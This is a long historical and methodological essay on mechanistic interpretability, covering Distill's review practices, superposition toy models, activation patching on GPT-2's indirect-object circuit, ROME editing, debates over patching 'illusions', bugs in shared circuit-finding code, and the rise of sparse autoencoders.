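Distill reviewed most submissions much as other journals did. Under its rules, an editor screened a submission in about one to four weeks, outside reviewers then took about one to three months, and anyone could read the reviews of published articles on GitHub. Threads had a looser process, in which people proposed articles in an open Slack channel, earlier authors in the thread decided which to include, and an uninvolved editor decided if those authors disagreed. The Circuits thread's front page asked readers to treat the content as "early stage exploratory research".

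In July 2021 Distill stopped taking submissions. Its editors (2021) wrote in *Distill Hiatus* that the volunteers who ran the journal had burned out, and that most papers would be better off published on their authors' own websites. They thought that informal review by colleagues is often faster and more useful than journal review, because authors have a reason to organise it quickly and reviewers are helping someone they know. They granted that journal review can catch errors and push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, but doubted that it does either very well. Olah and Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, helped draft the announcement.

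Olah and some of his colleagues had moved to Anthropic, where they started a second series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. According to its home page, the team would once have submitted its articles to Distill but now simply makes websites. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published the first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It defined mechanistic interpretability as trying to reverse engineer the computations of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They described the work as "very preliminary steps". Their models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and lacked the MLP layers that contain a normal transformer's neurons. They had made much less progress on those layers and called this a major weakness.

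A post like this can include features that a PDF can't, such as interactive diagrams, and its authors can add to it for years. Anthropic also published exercises, videos and descriptions of its software alongside the papers, so newcomers got problems and tools together with the theory. The cancer laboratories Fujimura studied had similar packages. Nobody outside the laboratory has to approve a post before it appears, so the amount of review depends on whom the authors ask.

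The team has usually been frank about how rough the material is. It asks viewers of its *Transformer Circuit Videos* to take them "with a big grain of salt" because errors are very possible. Anthropic also publishes regular collections of short notes called Circuits Updates. In *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), it described some items as minor points that were unlikely ever to become a paper. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), it asked readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing thoughts or preliminary experiments "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", and the October 2026 edition repeats the request word for word. In that edition of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. They call it a drop-in replacement for an earlier one and link to code, ready-made files and an online demo. A researcher can easily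 start using the tool without seeing the warning at the top of the page.

### A cat, a car and some dogs

*Zoom In* also contains the two examples that did most to turn researchers away from studying single neurons. One is a neuron labelled 4e:55, from an earlier Distill article, *Feature Visualization*. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets but no common pattern, which is evidence against it detecting some subtle shape that cats and cars share. Neurons like this make circuits very hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

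The other example is a circuit in InceptionV1. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car detector feeds several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues thought this was significant because the network already had a clean car neuron before mixing it with other things, so the mixing presumably served a purpose. They called this mixing superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer could still distinguish them.

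The evidence for this last step was weak. The step requires later neurons to recover the car from the mixture, but *Zoom In* showed only that the car detector fed the dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata says that nothing recovers the car and that he and Olah, who found the circuit together, misread it.

### How the toy models work

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that they knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network. To demonstrate it, they needed to know the true features, so they defined the features themselves.

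An input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number xᵢ is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, b is a list of constants that the network can adjust, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the loss

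L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Because m is smaller than n, the network must either drop some features or let them overlap.

The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. Suppose W gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and b is zero. The input (0.8, 0) becomes h = 0.8. Multiplying by the weights again gives (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), the original input. The input (0, 0.6) is also recovered exactly. But (0.8, 0.6) becomes h = 0.2 and is reconstructed as (0.2, 0), so the scheme fails when both features are active.

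Whether that failure matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and both are equally important, the expected loss from overlapping them is p²/3. Storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the second gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Overlap is better whenever p is below 4/7. If each feature is active 10% of the time, the loss from overlap is about a ninth of the loss from storing only one.

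Elhage and colleagues found that training produces the same behaviour. They gave a network 20 features and five numbers to store them in, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active, but it stored more features as they became rarer, at first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complicated arrangements. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, so the network could handle only 20. When the features were rare enough, it learned to handle more features than it had neurons by sharing neurons among them. Many of the shared neurons had one main feature and some weaker ones, a pattern that earlier researchers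 had seen in language models.

Before publishing, the team discussed its results with several outside researchers and later invited them to comment at the foot of the article. Staff at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, along with two researchers elsewhere, reproduced parts of the work. Redwood found that the results looked quite different when it replaced ReLU with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias term b, and found a solution that Elhage and colleagues hadn't expected, in which both features point in nearly the same direction. Few peer-reviewed papers get this much checking. But the team chose the commenters, and the replications tested whether the toy networks behave as described, which was never the main doubt.

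The main doubt is whether real networks do the same thing. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", though they expected superposition itself to carry over. The toy set-up assumes that there are more features than neurons and that few features are active at once. Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so nobody can check either assumption directly.

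### The new norm and the evidence behind it

If superposition is common, a researcher who interprets single neurons is interpreting mixtures of features. It makes more sense to decompose the activations into features first and interpret those, and this became the norm. *Toy Models* listed three ways to do this: train models that have no superposition, extract the features from an ordinary model afterwards, or reduce superposition in training and extract what remains. From 2023, most of the effort went into extraction with sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues also wanted a decomposition for safety. They hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers show that certain harmful mechanisms were absent, which testing cannot do.

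The citations behind this norm provide stronger evidence that polysemantic neurons exist than that superposition causes them. The evidence that they exist came from several groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite *Zoom In* along with papers by Mu and Andreas and by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The evidence that superposition is the cause was much narrower. *Toy Models* cites *Zoom In* and earlier work by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings may be a sum of vectors for each meaning. For neurons in a trained image or language model, the chain of citations ends at the car circuit. The toy experiments also showed that the mechanism can occur, and replications confirmed this several times.

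Later papers can also drop a claim's qualifications. *Zoom In* said that circuits spread features across neurons "presumably" to fit more of them in. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define polysemanticity as a single neuron encoding several features "to accommodate the model's limited number of neurons", which makes the guess about the cause part of the definition. Greenberg found the same thing in the muscle-disease literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe are more careful, describing polysemanticity as an observation and noting that sparse autoencoders still rely on assumptions about how models represent features. Two papers can't show how often authors drop such caveats, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's survey is an introduction for newcomers, who are least likely to know that a caveat is missing.

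Many of the people who adopted the norm, however, had tried and failed to read neurons in language models, so it was not a pure cascade. Elhage and colleagues had reported such a failure in 2021, and by 2022 Anthropic's team thought that clean neurons were rare in large language models. These failures were real evidence against studying single neurons with the tools of the time, but weaker evidence for superposition, because poor tools or badly designed networks could also have caused them.

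### Two communities

When the Circuits researchers moved to transformers, they entered a subject that language researchers had been working on since about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from the older community, argue that circuit analysis was new in computer vision but continued existing work in language. The newcomers' culture set them apart. Many came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

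Each side could easily miss the other's work. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could miss the random-network baselines and control tasks of 2018 and 2019. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that research databases don't list blog and forum posts. They searched one database for mechanistic interpretability in machine learning and found only 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning".

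When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, language researchers complained that they were rediscovering old results. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked on social media about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of related work, and Saxon blamed researchers who didn't read the language conferences' papers. Posts like these are better evidence of irritation than of how much work people duplicated. But the complaint had some basis, because language researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018. It applies less well to *Toy Models*, which has a long section on earlier work in neuroscience and mathematics and says outright that superposition wasn't a new idea.

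The mechanistic researchers stayed away from academic venues partly for practical reasons, such as the speed and interactive diagrams that Distill's editors valued, and partly because reviewers had no agreed way to judge the work. According to *Zoom In*, researchers usually wanted either a benchmark score or a study with human users, and a detailed account of a few neurons provides neither.

Safety was also a concern. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether interpretability findings might help people build more powerful networks faster than they help make them safe, and concluded that there is no general answer. A forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, argued that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. Olah wrote that his team weighs each release separately and has a formal review for difficult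 cases. Safety concerns explain the use of closed workshops better than the use of forums. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post preferred workshops "where you choose who to invite", but a LessWrong post is at least as easy to find as a conference paper. For most of what the community did publish, speed and a sympathetic audience probably mattered more.

The two communities have since grown closer, partly because of funding and student interest. Charities concerned with AI risk gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic work, and a Cornell professor reported in 2024 that aspiring doctoral students were overwhelmingly excited about it. Many language researchers began to call their own work mechanistic, so the word now has four meanings by Saphra and Wiegreffe's count, ranging from research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model to any research on interpretability. Olah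 coined the term to exclude methods such as gradient-based attribution, which mechanistic researchers now use themselves.

The older community's venues have gained less from this. Mechanistic researchers now submit to general machine-learning conferences and invite language researchers to speak at their own workshops, but in 2024 they still mostly stayed away from BlackboxNLP and the ACL's interpretability tracks. Nanda had conceded this lack of participation at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023. One deterrent had been the ACL's restrictions on posting drafts before review, which it has since dropped.

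## Activation patching, shared code and the courses that taught it, 2022 to 2024

From 2022, researchers who had given up on single neurons usually used activation patching to find which larger parts of a language model produce a given answer. This means copying activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes.

The best-known example uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head computes its own attention weights and moves information from earlier words to later ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification.

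Patching also needs a corrupted prompt. One option is to change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. Run it on the clean prompt and save every head's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's activation with the saved one.

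If the third run moves the answer back towards "Mary", the head carries information that the model needs for this task. To measure how far the answer moves, researchers use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the patch restores this share of it:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

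If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, the recovery is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the head restores half of the model's lost preference for "Mary". A head that carries nothing relevant scores 0, and one that works against the right answer scores below 0. Repeating the third run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones matter.

Even here, the result depends on the measure. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, the same three runs would give "Mary" probabilities of 95%, 27% and 73%, and recovery measured by probability would be 0.68.

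### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, chose this task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the remaining name. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

They worked backwards from the output using a refinement they called path patching. It changes a head's activation only along chosen routes, which separates the head's direct effect on a later component from effects that pass through other heads. Three late heads, the "name movers", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads steer the name movers' attention away from "John", relying on still earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that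 lower the score of the right answer.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside it with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. However, a simplified circuit that left out two of the classes of heads was about as faithful, so a high score couldn't show that the list of heads was complete.

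In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. But when they searched for sets of heads that would make the two diverge, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The simplified circuit did about as badly.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also found that the model has backup heads. Removing all three name mover heads at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. An experiment that removes heads can therefore make an important head look unimportant.

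Wang and colleagues predicted that if the model looks for repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well would confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the share was 0.4% when the extra mention was of "John". They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and stated in their introduction that the circuit fails the hardest tests. Later papers that used the circuit as a known answer had less reason to discuss these failures.

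### How the ROME paper got the credit

Activation patching was two years old by 2022. Mueller and colleagues trace the popularity of causal methods in interpretability to a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig and colleagues on gender bias in language models. Vig's group scored neurons and attention heads using causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the same year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between runs of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They presented this work at BlackboxNLP, the workshop that mechanistic researchers mostly avoided.

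In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published a paper on finding and editing facts in language models, usually called ROME, after its editing method. It used causal tracing, a variant of activation patching that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". Neel Nanda, who had co-written Anthropic's first paper on transformers, credited activation patching to ROME in a popular guide. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig's and Geiger's groups had applied the technique to neural networks first.

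The research papers were more accurate than the guide. Wang and colleagues described path patching as a generalisation of Vig's approach, and Nanda's own paper with Zhang cites Vig for the technique. The error was in teaching material, which newcomers are likely to read before the papers, whereas in the muscle-disease literature that Greenberg studied, the citations between papers were themselves distorted. Rivalry probably did not cause the error, since Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both Vig's paper and the ROME paper.

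A simpler explanation is that the technique had too many names. Papers called it causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and representation denoising, so anyone searching for "activation patching" could easily miss the work from 2020.

The mistake was unfair to the earlier researchers and also caused a practical problem. A newcomer who starts from ROME learns the version with random noise, which later did worst in tests. They may also miss Geiger's idea of first writing down a proposed algorithm, then checking whether swapping activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

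The indirect-object circuit has also been misattributed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that describes the circuit, attributes it to Anthropic, and gives TransformerLens tutorials as an example of where others replicated it. The answer gets the main classes of heads broadly right. When a model can recite these classes from memory, it is hard to test whether it could discover the circuit, so the fame of this example has made it less useful for evaluating automated researchers.

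### The library, the course and the mentoring programme

TransformerLens, a free library that Nanda began in 2022, lets researchers load a language model and read or overwrite any of its activations. Wang and colleagues released their code in a repository called Easy-Transformer, the library's earlier name, so students could repeat the patching experiment without first working out how to interrupt a model halfway through a calculation.

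Courses taught people to use activation patching. ARENA, a set of programming tutorials whose interpretability exercises are by Callum McDougall, has chapters on TransformerLens and activation patching. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key way into the field for people from outside machine learning. Nanda, a MATS mentor, lists activation patching in his guides among the few techniques a beginner must be able to program. He suggests practising on a simple model such as GPT-2 small and recommends the ARENA exercises. For a first project, he suggests a small extension of an existing paper.

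The library, the courses and the guides form a package in Fujimura's sense, and the indirect-object task is a very "doable" problem. The model is free and small, the answer is a single word, the code is already written, and there is a published circuit to compare with. But in his guides, Nanda also tells readers to assume that any result is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and people trained this way wrote some of the sharpest criticism of patching. Three researchers, two of them at MATS, wrote the 2023 paper on patching's "illusions" discussed below.

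Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called the indirect-object circuit the most studied in any language model. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because success is easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with earlier work on the circuit. The last reason is a clear example of Arthur's increasing returns, since every paper on the task makes it more useful for the next one.

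Researchers used the same task but had no standard measure of success on it. Wang and colleagues report 99.3% accuracy for GPT-2 small, a 2024 paper reports 91.6%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%. Wang and colleagues counted how often the model ranked the right name above the wrong one, and the others may have used stricter criteria or different sentences.

Researchers can also learn only so much from one small model. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to either name. They compared their circuit to a model organism in biology, a species that scientists study closely because what they learn should apply to others. Biologists can check whether it does by studying other species, but few papers make that check when most study the same organism.

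### Different settings, different heads

Patching was a standard technique before anyone had tested its settings systematically. Zhang and Nanda believed their September 2023 study was the first to do so. They noted that methods for corrupting prompts and measuring the effect tended to vary from paper to paper.

"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" first compared adding random noise with swapping a word for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In the search for stored facts in GPT-2 XL, layer importance peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with swapped words. On the indirect-object task, the two methods flagged different sets of heads.

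The name movers show why noise may mislead. On clean sentences they gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names redirected this attention to the other name, which is how the heads should work. Noise left 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, a split the model rarely encounters on ordinary text. Restoring the four heads that steer the name movers brought back the whole logit difference after a swap (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

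The choice of measure also mattered, because a probability cannot fall below zero, while a logit difference has no lower limit. When Zhang and Nanda measured probabilities, they could not detect one of the two heads that work against the right answer. After the swap, the right name's average probability was already 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points.

Zhang and Nanda's results also depended on which word they corrupted. When they corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the name movers, but when they corrupted the first two names, they found all three with almost every method. They recommended swapping words rather than adding noise, measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, and trying several choices of word. All the heads they detected were already in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which is decent evidence that the original search had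 found real components. But a researcher who ran only one version of the experiment would have missed much of the circuit.

### Storing a fact and editing it

The ROME software edits layer 6 of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, unless the user chooses another layer. ROME's developers set this default after tracing many facts and averaging the results. They reasonably assumed that a fact should be edited where the model stores it.

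In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer, then used ROME to replace the fact at that layer and recorded how well the edit worked. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

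ROME's edits scored above 96% at every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted edit success poorly with other editing methods, models and datasets, so the high scores are unlikely to be the full explanation. They also redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but it was still better to always edit an early-to-middle layer, regardless of the tracing results.

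Layer 6 was therefore a good default, though poorly justified. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information, but their result refutes the inference that a fact's location shows where an edit will work. ROME's success had made that inference seem safe. Been Kim, who had co-written the 2018 sanity checks for saliency maps, also co-wrote the Hase paper.

### Patches that open a new route

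Later researchers wanted to patch something smaller than a head or a layer. If a model stores a feature as a direction in its activations, one can copy only the part of the activation along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output in the expected way by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

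Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden value doesn't affect the output, and the second would if it weren't always zero. If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Normally x reaches the output only through the third value, but the patch makes it look as though the network stores x along the patched direction.

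Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They studied a layer between the name movers and the heads that steer them, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model give the right name. But when Makelov and colleagues trained a single direction within the layer to flip the answer, patching it cut the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same check made much less difference for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. There, the reduction was 140.7% before the check and 127.5% after. So the method can find features the model really uses, and the check helps distinguish them from pathways that are normally inactive.

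Idle routes could also explain Hase and colleagues' result. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, so an edit may work by activating an idle route in a layer that never stored the fact.

Geiger and several colleagues had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the direction, and they objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They rejected the word "illusion", arguing that an idle route is still a fact about the network. They also argued that the check can reject a direction that everyone agrees is sound. In the small network, x really travels through the third hidden value. Wu and colleagues calculate that a patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8 after they remove the part that has no effect on the output.

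This calculation depends on the length of the direction. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale the remainder, although Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length one. When the remainder is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5, as it should. But the misleading direction then gives 5 too, because only one direction in this tiny network can affect the output, so the example can't show whether the check works.

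Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about GPT-2. The supposedly illusory patch changed the model's final answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas patches in their own work often reach about 85%. They think the low figure means the search failed to find a feature. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference because several components often share a job, so one may matter without changing the answer alone. Both sides accept that a patch can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so a successful patch along a trained direction doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses that direction. But the 4.2% result is weak evidence that earlier studies mistakenly assumed it does.

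### What the 87% measured

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known papers that used patching or ablation, including ROME and the indirect-object paper. The methods differed in, among other things, whether they intervened on whole components or on the connections between them, what they replaced an activation with, and whether they did so at every word. No two of the seven papers used the same method in every respect, even though a common library and a common task had made the experiments much easier to run.

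Miller and colleagues then recalculated the 87% score for the indirect-object circuit under other reasonable choices. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they intervened at every word. Intervening on connections raised it to a median well above 100%, which means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because the circuit is a claim about specific connections at specific words, so this version tests it most directly.

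The score even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure on their data too. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual ones.

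Zhang and Nanda had responded to this variation by recommending some settings over others. Miller and colleagues argued that often no setting is correct in itself, because the choice of replacement helps define the task. Replacing a head's activation with zero removes everything it carries, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what identifies the particular name. A circuit that passes the second test explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next. On this view, researchers should state which question they are asking, and a single standard setting would hide the difference between these questions.

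### Errors in shared code

These disputes were about deliberate choices, not bugs in TransformerLens. Shared tools do have bugs, though. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, used AutoCircuit, Miller and colleagues' library for automatic circuit search, to study 15,840 analysis settings. One of AutoCircuit's seven documented search objectives doesn't run, because the code computes an error against a whole number where it needs a decimal. This kind of bug wastes time but can't put a wrong number into a paper, because the run crashes. Mahale confirmed that every failed run came from this objective, left the code as it was and dropped the objective from the study.

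Errors that leave the program running are more dangerous. The nearest documented case in this literature involves ACDC, an automatic circuit finder that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. They compared it with two older methods on tiny transformers built from known programs, so the right circuit was known in advance. Miller and colleagues found two mismatches in the comparison. The list of correct connections assumed that activations were replaced with zero, but all three methods replaced them with activations from another input, or approximated doing so. The two older methods also scored whole components, and the code converted these into scores for connections in a way that could make it impossible to rank the connections correctly. After Miller and colleagues corrected both mismatches, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. The team acknowledges Conmy's help, which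 probably made the problems easier to find.

Shared code prevents many errors of this kind, because more people read it and a correction reaches everyone. But the errors that remain are harder to detect. Suppose 50 laboratories each write their own patching code, and each version has a 10% chance of a serious bug. About five laboratories will get wrong results, and the other 45 will be able to show it. If all 50 use one library with the same chance of a bug, there is a 90% chance that none of them are wrong and a 10% chance that they all are. If they are all wrong, repeating an experiment with the same library will reproduce the mistake. A library with many users should have well below a 10% chance of a serious bug, so sharing is very likely the better choice, but somebody still has to write a second version and compare the two. AutoCircuit partly does this for ACDC, but it was designed for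 models loaded through TransformerLens, so it offers less protection against an error in TransformerLens itself.

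## How sparse autoencoders became the default, 2023 to 2024

Activation patching can show that a head or a layer matters to an answer, but not what the numbers inside it represent. From 2023, most mechanistic researchers tried to read those numbers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are meant to separate features stored in superposition. Christopher Potts of Stanford University wrote a rap about the field's methods. In his notes on it, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), he recalls that from late May 2024 to late March 2025 people used "mech-interp" to mean only SAEs, which he likens to using "carpentry" to mean hammers.

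### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The first, the encoder, takes a list of activations x from one place in the model and computes a strength for each of the SAE's features:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU again turns negative numbers into zeros. The second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ. It rebuilds x by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

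x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

An SAE usually has many more features than x has numbers, so it could copy x perfectly without finding anything meaningful. The training loss therefore has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths. Each direction has length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

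Suppose x is (3, 4) and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly from 3 units of the first and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 units of the third, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate this feature most strongly and tries to name what they have in common, so nobody has to label anything in advance.

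The penalty also makes SAEs underestimate the strength of features, which researchers call shrinkage. If an SAE with one feature has to reproduce the number 2, with λ = 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f. This is smallest at f = 1.5, so the SAE underestimates the feature even though it has found the right one. Potts also points out that the penalty depends only on the total strength. A concept with strength 5 gets the same penalty whether the SAE uses one feature or splits it into two with strengths 2 and 3, so the "true" features aren't uniquely determined.

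Three SAE variants from 2024 were designed to produce sparsity without shrinkage. Gated SAEs, from Google DeepMind, use one calculation to decide which features are on and another to set their strengths. OpenAI's TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty on strength. JumpReLU SAEs, also from Google DeepMind, have a threshold for each feature and set any strength below it to zero. If the encoder gives strengths of 5, 2, 0.3 and 0.1, TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 both keep the 5 and the 2 unchanged. On another input, JumpReLU might keep one feature or all four, whereas TopK would still keep two.

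### From a forum post to Golden Gate Claude

The idea is much older than language models. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images down into sparse combinations of simple patterns, as a model of how the brain represents what an animal sees. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, credit them with starting dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. Olshausen and Field's sparse factors stood for neurons, whereas SAE researchers treat neurons as the data and look for the factors behind them. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues trained an SAE called SPINE on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word. Potts believes this was the first use of an SAE to understand learned representations of language, and thinks such early work deserves much more credit than it has had.

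Mechanistic interpretability researchers took up the method after a December 2022 forum post, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) of the AI safety company Conjecture. The team made artificial activations from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions. A simple sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered almost all of them, even when it had up to eight times as many features as it needed. This slightly surprised the team because the SAE could have found other directions that reconstructed the data equally well.

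Sharkey and colleagues' results on a real language model with six layers were inconclusive. SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different features, which shouldn't happen if they were all finding the true features. They warned that for the largest models the method might cost more than training the models. They also reported "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model with activations 256 numbers long stored more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure, because many people seemed to read too much into it despite the caveats.

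*Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (June 2023) reproduced the artificial-data result and released its own code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, supervised by Sharkey, moved on to real models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Their SAE features scored higher on an automated interpretability test than neurons or features from other decomposition methods. They could also identify which features mattered for the indirect-object task more precisely than with those other methods. They presented the work at a workshop that year and at a main conference in 2024.

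Anthropic published its own SAE paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), on 4 October 2023. The team studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and trained an SAE with 4,096 features that they examined closely. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which one of these features was active, and 98% where it was strongly active. No single neuron behaved similarly. A team member then scored samples from 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

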